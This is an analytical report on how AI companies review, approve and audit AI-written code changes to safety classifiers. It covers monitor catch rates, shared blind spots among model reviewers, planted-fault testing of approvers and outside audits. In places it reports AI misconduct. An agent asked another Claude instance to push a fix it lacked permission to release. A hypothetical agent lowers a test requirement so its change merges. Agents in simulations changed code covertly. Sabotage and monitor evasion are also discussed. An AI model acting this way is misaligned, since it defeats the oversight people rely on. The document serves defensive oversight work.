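In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that this is the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, because the attribution has gaps and people didn't write all the other lines by hand. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that counting lines exaggerates the productivity gain, but someone still has to review those lines, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck.

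*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from an ordinary, mid-sized software company. It covers 802 developers at the company, whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

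The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People left written comments on only 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the total grew faster, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

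A safeguards team could have the same problem. By the earlier queue formula, if a specialist can review 10 changes a day and the number arriving rises from 3 to 9.3 a day, approval takes ten times as long.

### Flat revert rates

The extra code didn't seem to break much. He and his colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. The share that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

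This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since a wave of crashes would probably have led to more reversals. The merge rate is less informative, because the review that determines it had itself become more automated. The revert rate also depends on people noticing faults:

$$\text{revert rate} = p \times q$$

Here $p$ is the share of changes that are faulty and $q$ is the share of those that somebody notices and reverses. If 2% of changes are faulty and people reverse half of them, the revert rate is 1%. If 4% are faulty and people reverse a quarter of them, the rate is still 1%. If people read less of the code, the faulty share could rise while the share they reverse falls.

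For safeguards, $q$ may already be very low, because a weakened classifier doesn't cause an outage. He and colleagues also warn that developers may have given AI the safer changes, and that reverts make up a smaller share of changes when the number of changes grows quickly. Their results should reassure a company worried that AI-written code will break its chat service, but not one worried that such code will weaken its classifier.

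### Who answers for the change

When an engineer proposes a threshold of 0.55, a reviewer can ask her why she didn't choose 0.53. If an agent chose the number, the engineer may know only what she told it to do. The agent can offer a reason, but like the Replit agent's claim to have "panicked", it may be plausible without being true.

The simplest solution is to make the engineer responsible for whatever she submits. She should attach her original instructions to the AI agent and be able to explain every part of the change. If she can't say why the agent edited the routing code, for example, the reviewer should send the change back. This will slow her down, but otherwise the reviewer has to do the thinking she skipped.

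The company has to decide who counts as the author of a change that an AI system writes. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a change, the agent opens the pull request from its own account, and the engineer approves it from hers. A rule that only requires the author and approver to use different accounts would allow this, even though the same person requested and approved the change. The company should treat the engineer as the author and require approval from someone else.

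Evidence from open-source projects suggests that reviewers sometimes let AI-written changes through easily. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code submitted 67.5% of all AI-assisted pull requests, and these got faster approval and less scrutiny than work by core members. The pattern was reversed for pull requests written without AI. Requiring a code owner's approval would address this lack of scrutiny.

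*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use had a formal review by somebody other than the author. The rate for those with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. A few very active people may therefore account for most of the gap.

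The study found much lower review rates among contributors it calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% when counting only repositories that stayed active throughout. But it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so these contributors already worked with less review than others.

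Reviewers sometimes pay at least as much attention to AI-written code as to human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, but that pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge, after accounting for their size, author and month. The difference may come from the tasks people give to agents, since small, well-defined changes are quicker to approve.

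### What Anthropic automates

Anthropic's 2026 accounts of its review process show a shift away from human review. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) said that people reviewed some research code, and the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, before it entered the company's shared codebases. A Claude model also checked proposed changes for common errors, obvious security flaws and mismatches between their stated purpose and actual effects. Where appropriate, automatic tests checked security *invariants*, conditions that should always hold, such as two servers being unable to send each other traffic.

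In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes a later process that reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Several AI agents review each pull request, each looking for a narrow type of problem, and conventional scanning tools and invariant tests run alongside them.

Anthropic sorts its code by risk. Entire codebases still require strict human approval, but Claude can review and merge some changes elsewhere. The company logs each automated approval and the reasons for it, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier changes. A new AI reviewer starts in *shadow mode*, where it comments on changes but a person decides whether to approve them. Staff also test the reviewers by trying to insert malicious changes.

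Clinton doesn't give the share of changes that Claude merges without a person's approval, the size of the human sample, or a list of what counts as truly critical. Safety classifiers presumably count, but a threshold in a settings file might not.

Removing human review also changes Anthropic's argument about risk. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 considers how an AI model could cause severe harm by tampering with its developer's code or decisions. As illustrative extremes, Anthropic would consider such harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it, and highly plausible if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight. Anthropic rated the actual risk from Opus 4.6 as very low. But as people review less, that rating has to depend more on evidence that the models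 have no dangerous goals and that monitoring would catch them if they did.

### How well the automated reviewers work

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. All of these bugs had got past whatever checks Anthropic had at the time, so the test gives some idea of how much an automated reviewer can add.

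Anthropic's result doesn't show that Claude could replace human reviewers, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught and Claude might have missed. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless changes Claude would have flagged. The result may not apply to AI-written code either, because the company describes the bugs as mistakes by its engineers, and Claude might be worse at finding mistakes in code it wrote itself.

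The test may also have been too easy. Clinton says the review agents can use information about past incidents. If the reviewer in the test could look up the incidents Anthropic was testing it on, the true figure would be lower.

Clinton also reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% as Anthropic gained confidence in the agents' findings. This figure is based on comments and doesn't measure what share of faults the agents find. The agents now have to write a proof that each finding is valid, which should reduce false alarms. Clinton also cites the software company Intercom, which automatically approves 19% of its pull requests and reported 35% less downtime from breaking code changes while its deployments doubled, though other improvements could explain the drop in downtime.

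Anthropic has published catch rates for a related task, in which an AI supervisor looks for harmful actions by agents during coding sessions. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic cases based on subtle attacks, 98% of 46 cases in another set, and all 37 in a set of simple cases. A determined attacker would probably evade the supervisor more often than these test cases did. According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring pipeline and found several new weaknesses, only some of which the company has patched.

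People also have trouble with this kind of task. Claude Code usually asks an employee before it runs a command that isn't on the employee's allowed list. Anthropic says this check appears weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the employee's request, probably because nearly all commands are harmless and people stop being careful. Most users also approve code changes and simple commands automatically. A specialist who has approved hundreds of harmless threshold changes could become careless in the same way, although signing off on a safeguard is a more deliberate decision than approving a command.

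Anthropic does not report a human catch rate to compare with the supervisor's 91%. A fair comparison would have people and models review the same changes, with the same time and information they would have at work.

### When a second approval adds little

Clinton argues that Anthropic's specialised review agents "do not share biases and blindspots". Separating them should help with some errors. An agent that checks only access rights won't get distracted by a formatting problem, and a malicious instruction hidden in one agent's material may never reach another. But if the agents all run on the same model, they have the same training. If that model doesn't recognise a certain route to a nerve agent as dangerous, splitting the review among five agents won't necessarily help. If the same model also wrote the change, it may have missed the danger then too.

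For two reviewers, $A$ and $B$, the chance that a harmful change gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

Suppose an automated reviewer misses 30% of harmful changes. If a second one made its errors independently, the two would both miss only 9%. But suppose 20% of harmful changes are of a kind the model never recognises, and each copy independently misses 12.5% of the rest. One copy still misses 30%, but a second copy now helps much less:

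| Reviewers | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if the copies share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One automated reviewer | 30% | 30% |
| Two copies | 9% | 21% |
| Five copies | 0.2% | 20% |
| One automated reviewer and a specialist | 18% | 18% |

The specialist in the last row catches only 40% of harmful changes, far fewer than the model, but she is as likely to catch a change in the model's blind spot as any other harmful change. Adding her therefore helps more than adding even a hundred more copies of the model.

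This works only if she reads the change herself. If she skims it because the model has approved it, her catch rate might fall to 10%, and 27% of harmful changes would get through. The company could ask her to record her own view before showing her the model's verdict. It could also use a second model from another developer, though models trained on much of the same public text may miss some of the same faults. Running the classifier on stored jailbreaks is a better check for many faults, because the result doesn't depend on anyone understanding the code.

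### People, models or both

One position is that a person should sign off on every change to protected code. This makes somebody responsible for each decision and adds a reviewer whose errors are less likely to match the model's. It also keeps a person involved if a model starts acting against its developer's wishes.

The main objection is that people can't keep up and may approve changes without reading them. Many reviewers at He and colleagues' company seem to have done this. About half of all pull requests there got a human approval without a written comment, both before and after AI use became widespread. Some of those reviewers may have read the code and found nothing to say, but the company couldn't tell from the approvals alone.

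Another approach is to let AI reviewers approve changes and have people check a sample afterwards. A model can read every line at any hour, which leaves people time to examine a few changes properly. This is reasonable for ordinary code, but for safeguards the sample catches too few harmful changes. If people check 5% of approvals at random and catch 40% of the harmful changes they see, they find only 2% of those the model let through, and by then the changes may be live. Sampling riskier changes more often improves this, but only if the company can tell which ones are risky. Sampling is more useful for estimating how often the AI reviewer makes mistakes than for preventing a particular mistake.

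The remaining option is for the model to review the change first, the author to fix whatever it finds, and a specialist to then decide whether to approve the change. She doesn't have to spend time on typing errors and missing tests, so she can think about whether 0.55 is a reasonable threshold. This is slower than automated review alone, and she may trust the model too much.

For most protected code, using both seems best. Since the protected part should be small, people can read every change to it even if AI writes most of the company's other code. If too many changes still arrive, the company can add approvers, limit how many changes agents submit, or move routine ones into a pre-agreed change plan. The length of the queue shouldn't determine which changes people read. He et al. similarly recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may go ahead without human review, setting targets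 for both the depth and coverage of review, and tracking the code that people no longer check.

If automated reviewers improved and tests showed that people almost never caught a harmful change the model had missed, human review would add little protection against faults. A company might still want a person to decide how much risk to accept, but that person could set the limits in a plan instead of reading every change.

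### What an agent may approve

An agent shouldn't approve its own change, for the same reason that an engineer shouldn't. Having another agent approve it helps only if the first agent can't control or direct the second.

Clinton describes an incident involving an agent that investigates faults in Anthropic's live systems. The agent could read production logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it couldn't release a fix. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude instance on Slack on its own initiative and asked that instance, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate caught this, as Anthropic had intended.

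The first agent was presumably just trying to repair the fault. But if the second had also had permission to approve and release code, the two could have changed a live system without any person agreeing to it. When a company sets an agent's permissions, it therefore has to account for what the agent can get other agents to do. Clinton concludes that companies should limit agents' access and actions, and that these limits shouldn't depend on a model's instructions or on what people believe it can do.

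An agent also shouldn't be able to edit the rules that bind it. These include the list of code owners, the required tests, the automated reviewer's prompt, the monitor's settings and the list of commands the agent may run without asking. Suppose our engineer tells an agent to get her new threshold merged, but with that threshold the classifier catches only 92% of the stored harmful prompts and the test requires 94%. The agent could get the threshold merged by lowering the requirement to 92%, and it may treat this as an ordinary way to complete its task. It can propose a different test, but a person who isn't waiting for the threshold should decide whether to accept it.

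Instructions for writing code can need protection too. Anthropic keeps its secure coding guidelines in files called CLAUDE.md, which Claude reads as it works. When an agent discovers a new type of bug, the company updates the relevant file so that later code avoids it. This is a good way to prevent repeated mistakes, but a bad update could introduce the same fault into many later changes. Clinton doesn't say who approves these updates, but a code owner should approve them for agents that work on safeguards.

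The company also has to be careful about letting a model decide which changes a person sees. Anthropic lets teams approve their own projects at the security planning stage if Claude rates the launch as sufficiently low-risk, so Claude's rating determines whether a team needs anyone else's approval. For protected code, it is safer to base this decision on the file's location, which an agent can't change by describing an edit as minor. Moving a protected file should also require approval.

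Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found in simulations that AI agents sometimes changed code covertly, so the company should enforce these limits through permissions.

Agents can still make some changes alone. Under a pre-agreed change plan, an agent could move the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 once the tests pass, just as an engineer could. The company should suspend that permission when it upgrades the agent's model and return the agent to shadow mode until staff have tested the new version.

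## How the controls are audited

The company in the example now has a list of protected code, software that blocks unapproved changes, and approvers for the changes that need a decision. Its board, a customer or a regulator may still want somebody else to check that these controls work. The auditor has to find out whether the company has a reliable way of deciding on changes such as a new threshold for the weapons classifier, but she doesn't have to decide whether 0.55 is a good threshold.

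### Design, compliance and effect

An approval rule can fail because it is badly designed, because people don't follow it, or because it makes no difference to the risk. Anthropic's rule was badly designed: contractor traffic went unfiltered because nobody had thought of the platforms involved as a risk. At xAI, someone got around the review process in May 2025. The FCA questioned whether change advisory boards were effective.

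An auditor therefore needs different evidence for each question:

| Question | Evidence about the classifier threshold | What this evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule well designed? | The list of protected files, the approvers' powers, and every route by which someone could change the value | Whether people use those routes |
| Did people follow it? | Approval records, matched to the values the servers used | Whether approvers read what they approved |
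| Did it reduce risk? | Faults that approvers caught, and attacks on versions before and after each change | How many harmful changes nobody has discovered |

The third question is the hardest, because a year without a known harmful release could mean that approvers stopped the bad changes, that nobody proposed any, or that some went live unnoticed. Attacking the classifier directly provides better evidence. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), a public list of safety goals, describes an automated system that looks for jailbreaks in the company's biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic compared the system with outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people for finding weaknesses. The system matched or beat the best human submission on each of eight questions for each of three generations of classifier, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

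An auditor could run a system like this on the classifier at 0.50 and at 0.55 to measure how the approved change affected its resistance. The auditor could also run it on versions that approvers rejected. If those are no easier to beat than the approved versions, the approvers probably aren't identifying the dangerous changes. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of its three generations of the classifier, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes it approved made the classifier harder to beat.

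### Following one change

Suppose the auditor wants to examine the increase from 0.50 to 0.55. The obvious place to start is the engineer's request, but this would only lead her to changes that somebody requested. It is better to start from a server that handled real users and work backwards:

1. She picks a server and a time, and finds out which threshold and which version of the classifier were in use. The threshold was 0.55.
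2. She finds the deployment record that put this value there, and the build or settings record that links it to a version of the source.
3. She finds the pull request that introduced 0.55 and checks that the approval covers the final edit.
4. She checks that the approver was a code owner *on that date*, was not the author, and had not asked an AI agent to write the change.
5. She reruns the required tests on the approved version and compares the results with those the approver saw.
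6. She reads the request and asks the approver why the evidence was good enough.

If the audit trail breaks at the second step, someone may have typed the value directly into a settings panel. If it breaks at the fourth, the company has a record of approval but not a valid sign-off. The fifth step matters because an approver can make a careful decision based on a wrong test result, as would have happened with the stored prompts that leaked into the classifier's training data.

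The auditor should then trace a few approved requests forward to the servers to find changes that were only partly deployed. For example, if an approved fix for a jailbreak reached only nine of ten server groups, the tenth would still be vulnerable, and tracing the change from one of the other nine back to its approval would not reveal this.

### What a sample can show

An auditor might need half a day to follow one change, so she can't follow 10,000. Auditors usually test a sample, often about 25 cases for a control that operates many times a day.

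If every change in a random sample of $n$ passes, the highest failure rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Changes sampled, all approved | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of including at least one of 10 unapproved changes among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 2.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 2,600 | 0.1% | 95% |

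A clean sample of 25 is therefore consistent with more than 1,100 unapproved changes in 10,000. It is good evidence that the company hasn't abandoned its rule, which may be all a customer wants to know about a billing system. For a weapons classifier, ten unapproved changes in 10,000 could be a serious problem, and a sample of 25 would miss all ten about 97.5% of the time.

Auditors can find common faults in small samples if they check for them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained on the chain of thought of its model Claude Mythos Preview in around 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second independent incident of its kind, and Anthropic had a rule against the practice. A random sample of 25 episodes would have included an affected one about 88% of the time,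 so a small audit that checked for this fault would probably have caught it.

Anthropic's misconfigured hacking evaluations are a larger example of the same thing. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, and the company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to conduct a retrospective review. Anthropic says it began reading the transcripts on 23 July 2026 and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. The earliest incidents were in April.

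Before this, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling was a poor way to find the three intrusions into real organisations. If each happened in a single run, a 1% sample would have had only a 3% chance of including any of them. The open internet connection was far more common. Even if it affected only 5% of evaluation runs, a random sample of 60 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one affected run. Testing whether the sandbox could reach the internet would also have exposed the fault. Auditors should sample for the conditions that make harm possible, because these are usually much more common than the harm.

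The auditor should also supplement random selection. She can examine every emergency override, every change an administrator made alone, and every change to the approval rules, since there should be few of these and a deliberate evasion would most likely be among them. Random sampling is still useful for the other changes because the company can't predict which ones she will choose.

### Comparing everything that ran with everything approved

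A computer can check a much simpler question for every change, which is whether an approval exists. Let $D$ be the set of all versions and settings that ran on the servers during the year, and $A$ the set that had valid approval when they ran. The auditor wants to know whether

$$D \setminus A = \varnothing$$

or in words, whether anything ran that nobody had approved. If ten of 10,000 versions lacked approval, this comparison would list all ten, at far less cost than reading 2,600 of them. The company already has the main ingredients if it keeps signed build records and checks them at deployment. The auditor's comparison repeats that check from outside, using the records of what ran, so it would also catch a deployment check that had stopped working.

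The auditor should use a full comparison of changes against approval records to find missing approvals. The comparison can't be used to judge the quality of the approvals that exist, so she should spend her own time reviewing a sample of them.

Anthropic says it has a prototype, running on real traffic, that checks whether a model's answers came from a specific set of *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. It also now signs all model output in its internal traffic, which has already caught one extremely rare, harmless integrity fault. An auditor could eventually use such a system to check models as well as code, and to detect that somebody had swapped an approved model for an altered one even if the deployment records looked normal.

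### What missing logs hide

Both methods depend on the records being complete. Suppose a company recorded 10,000 changes, all of them approved, and engineers made another 50 through a settings panel that keeps no log. The auditor will find a failure rate of zero, and a larger sample won't help, because the 50 changes aren't in the records she samples from.

Because Anthropic's contractor traffic carried an internal-use flag, anyone auditing the classifier from its own logs would have concluded that it worked. According to The Next Web, the company could find that traffic later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

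The simplest protection is for the auditor to compare counts from two independent systems, which doesn't require reading any conversations. The servers that run a model count its answers to manage capacity, and the classifier counts the exchanges it checks. If the servers count 133 million more than the classifier does, and approved exemptions don't account for the difference, some exchanges are bypassing the classifier.

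The auditor can also have the company send a harmless marked event through each logging system every hour. If one doesn't arrive, she knows that the log stopped working and when. Without these events, an hour with no flags could mean either that there were no attacks or that the log had stopped working.

Sparse records cause a milder version of the same problem. ai.rud.is points out that the incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all happened in the part of its internal traffic that the company sampled at only 0.2%. This was partly bad luck, but an auditor should treat a low incident count from a sparsely monitored system as weak evidence.

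### Testing the approvers

A valid approval record shows that the right person approved a change, but not whether approvers notice harmful changes. To test this, a company can have a small team write changes with hidden faults, such as a routing rule that skips the classifier for one group of accounts, and submit them through the normal process. This is the most direct way to measure how often approvers catch harmful changes, which neither the software surveys nor the FCA measured.

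The result will be imprecise at first. If approvers catch 12 of 30 planted faults, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 59%. The company would need roughly 120 planted faults to halve that range. A specialist who reviews ten changes a day sees about 2,500 in a year, so 120 would make up about 5% of her work. This is a real burden, but a manageable one when spread over a year.

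The team has to make sure that a planted fault can't reach users if an approver misses it. It can register each fault in advance with the deployment check, which then blocks its release even if it's approved. Approvers should know that the company plants faults, but not when, and managers shouldn't use the results to punish individuals. Otherwise approvers will start rejecting anything unusual to protect themselves.

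The faults also have to resemble real ones. If they are too easy to spot, the measured catch rate will be too high, and if the same team writes them all, approvers may learn its habits. Old faults from the company's own incident records are useful because someone once approved or failed to notice them.

How much of the system the test covers also matters. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. A component can pass such a test while the code that sends traffic to it is broken, so an auditor should ask where the planted faults entered and which parts of the system they had to pass through.

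Other signs of careless approval are cheaper to collect but harder to interpret.

*Review time* can show that a review didn't happen, as when someone approves 400 changed lines in 30 seconds. But a specialist with the test results can properly judge a one-digit threshold change in three minutes, and a long review time may only mean that the approver left the page open while away. The auditor should compare the time with the size and difficulty of the change, and count only the time the approver had the change open.

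An approver's reasons for rejecting changes are more informative than the rejection rate, which will be low even for good approvers. If an approver sent back 40 changes last year, the auditor can ask how many were rejected for weak evidence about harmful prompts and how many for badly named variables. The auditor should also count changes that authors revised or withdrew after the approver questioned them, since a good approver often improves a change without formally rejecting it.

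Both low and high override counts can be misleading. A team that never uses the emergency override may have fast approvers, or it may have an administrator who makes urgent changes without logging an override. The auditor can tell these apart by comparing the override log with the list of administrator actions. She should also check how many overrides received their later review on time, and how many temporary changes are still in place.

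None of these figures makes a good target. If managers reward longer reviews, approvers will leave pages open without reading them, and if managers reward rejections, approvers will reject changes over minor points such as variable names. The figures are more useful for choosing which approvals to read closely.

### A check that found nothing new

A second check sometimes finds nothing that the first one missed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of checking a representative sample of its training data and rewards for "egregious inconsistencies" with Claude's Constitution that Claude itself could detect. On 19 October, it reported that the check had found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, so it no longer ran the check routinely. A recent rerun on a sample also flagged nothing.

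The check may have found nothing for either of two reasons, which an outside observer cannot tell apart. It may have been redundant because the existing reviews already catch every egregious inconsistency. In that case it only takes up staff time, and stopping it would free them for more useful work. Or it may have been insensitive, and would have found nothing even if the data had contained serious problems.

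Anthropic hasn't published how many problems the check found independently. That number would help to estimate the share of problems that the existing reviews miss. Suppose the check flagged 20 inconsistencies on its own and the existing reviews had already caught all 20. If the check and the reviews made their errors independently, the 95% upper bound on the share that the reviews miss would be about 14%. If the check flagged nothing, it would provide no such bound.

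The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since the check looked for problems Claude could detect and the existing reviews may rely on Claude too.

A company can test whether a check works by running it on data with a known fault. Anthropic had suitable examples in its own training data, such as the dataset with a bug that taught a model to behave badly as well as to report doing so. The check's empty results are reassuring if it flags that dataset when it is mixed into a clean sample, but otherwise they don't justify any conclusion. Anthropic may have run this test without mentioning it, but its public explanation relies only on the empty results.

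Even so, Anthropic may have been right to stop the routine check. It kept its other reviews and reran the check at least once afterwards. It had already found more serious problems by other means, including faults in over 10% of its production training environments during the April freeze. But those faults are also a reason for caution, because they were present in the same year that this check found nothing new.

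If a second approver has agreed with the first on every change for a year, the company should test whether she catches planted faults before deciding whether to remove her.

### What the main standards require

Customers often ask for evidence that a supplier meets a recognised security standard. The main ones all cover change control, in general terms:

| Standard | What it requires | What an audit against it shows |
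|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | The company authorises, documents, tests, approves and implements changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures | Type 1: suitable design on one date. Type 2: also that the controls operated over a period |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022, control 8.32 | Changes to information systems go through change management procedures | That an outside body has certified the security management system |
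| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The company controls planned changes and reviews the consequences of unintended ones, with further controls on testing, deploying and logging AI systems | That an outside body has certified the AI management system |
| NIST SP 800-53, CM-3 and CM-5 | CM-3: the organisation reviews, approves and records controlled changes. CM-5: it enforces limits on who can make them | Depends on the assessment, since NIST publishes a catalogue of controls and not a certificate |

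Independent accounting firms write SOC 2 reports using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers only the design of a control, so a customer who wants to know whether people followed the approval rule needs a Type 2 report. Under the two ISO standards, a company can leave out a listed control if it documents a good reason, and customers can't tell from the certificate alone which controls the company left out.

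CM-5 requires a company to restrict who can make changes to a system. Without that restriction, it could review every proposed change perfectly under CM-3 and still let fifty engineers edit the live threshold without proposing anything. Optional additions to the two controls require two people to authorise changes to chosen components and require the organisation to review its systems for unauthorised changes. Both additions would be worth adopting for a safety classifier.

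None of these standards requires a company to treat a classifier threshold as sensitive. The company defines the system that the auditor examines and sorts its own changes by importance. If it describes its customer product and leaves out its contractor platforms, the auditor can issue a clean report without examining those platforms. The standards also mostly cover whether the company has a procedure and follows it, so an audit provides much better evidence of the controls' design and of compliance with them than of their effect. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI developers typically disclose ISO and SOC 2 certifications, but reports little evidence that outside assurance extended to company-wide governance or compliance with frontier safety frameworks.

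### Internal audit

Gomez and colleagues propose filling this gap with *internal audit*, a team inside the company that checks its controls and reports directly to the board. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. An internal auditor can see source code and incident records that a company would hesitate to share with outsiders, and reporting to the board gives her some protection from the managers whose work she examines.

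The researchers divide audits into model, system and governance levels. A model-level audit might test whether a classifier blocks harmful answers under attack. A system-level audit would test logging and access controls, and a governance-level audit would examine release decisions and override powers. Most change control belongs to the system and governance levels, where they expect findings to stay valid for longer and cost less to obtain. This seems right for audits of the approval procedure, but a test of how an approved change affected the model can go out of date as quickly as any other model test.

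Annual audits would be too infrequent for some controls. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days, so a company could release three models between audits. They suggest auditing different controls at different frequencies. For example, running versions could be compared with approvals continuously, while an auditor reviews the approvers' powers once a year.

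The company can also bring in outside specialists under an internal head of audit. This would help with the weapons classifier, because few auditors know enough chemistry to judge the test prompts. The specialists could examine the most sensitive material in a secure room, or for a limited time, without taking copies. Independence is harder to secure, because an internal auditor still works for the company and may own its shares, and the board that reads the audit report may want the launch to go ahead.

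### What METR could verify

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed public example of an outsider checking an AI company's claims. It examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Although the review isn't about code changes, it gives a good idea of what an outside auditor can and can't establish with the access companies currently allow.

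Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The company reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR obtained the survey questions and found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

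Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted each of them and said that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question for the threshold Anthropic meant, and explains that the company had counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and removed the point from a second version of its review, written for the corrected report.

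Only someone with access to the material behind the summary could have found that error. An auditor of code changes should look for the same error, because a company that reports "no unapproved changes" may have counted changes with missing approval records as approved.

METR saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees, so it could not rule out strong pressure on them, though it had no reason to expect it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but judged that the report's evidence didn't establish this. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, over months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

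An auditor of code changes would rarely have that kind of outside evidence. METR and thousands of other people can test a released model themselves, but nobody outside the company can observe who approved a threshold in March. The auditor of an approval rule therefore depends more on access to internal records than METR did here.

METR conducted its review under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication entirely, but did neither. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which made the veto less dangerous because people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

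For an earlier review of this kind, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR acknowledged that it had assumed many of the company's claims were made in good faith, and that its methods wouldn't be robust to a developer trying to manipulate the review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the work to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside those companies could operate outside their developers' control. These reviews improve on companies' own statements, but all of them depended on companies agreeing to take part.

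### Anthropic's plans for outside review and central records

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company will commission a third party roughly once a year to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it can show whether the right people approved a Risk Report but not whether the report was correct. Because the policy has no rule about who may change safeguard code, Anthropic could pass this review even if changes to a classifier threshold were badly controlled.

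The other check is an external review of the Risk Report. The policy requires one only if the report covers a highly capable model *and* redacts so much that outside readers can't judge its conclusions. Otherwise, a review is optional unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust demands one. The Trust hadn't demanded one for the August 2026 report, despite that report's disclosures about contractor traffic. The Trust must approve the reviewing organisation, which can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and can publish criticism as long as it leaves out confidential information.

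For the August report, Anthropic also had its own model, Mythos 5, review the draft. The model had an obvious conflict of interest but much broader access, which included internal Slack channels, documents and code. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. It described the section as candid and largely faithful, but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported, and objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted an informative incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair.

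No human reviewer could search so much material in 24 minutes, so this kind of review is a promising way to find things for people to investigate. But it is poor evidence that nothing else was wrong, because Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose its instructions and controlled its access, and the report was partly about whether models like the reviewer can be trusted.

By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development activities. It plans to have AI systems analyse the records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by employees or AI models. If it succeeds, an auditor could use one set of records to trace a change from the request to the servers and to compare everything that ran with everything that was approved. Both jobs are much slower when the records are spread across dozens of systems.

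What the audits cover depends largely on what Anthropic counts as critical, and before April 2026 it might well have left out its contractor platforms. A central store is also a tempting target for tampering, so the people and models whose actions it records shouldn't be able to edit it. The Roadmap's goals are targets that Anthropic promises to grade itself against in public, not firm commitments.

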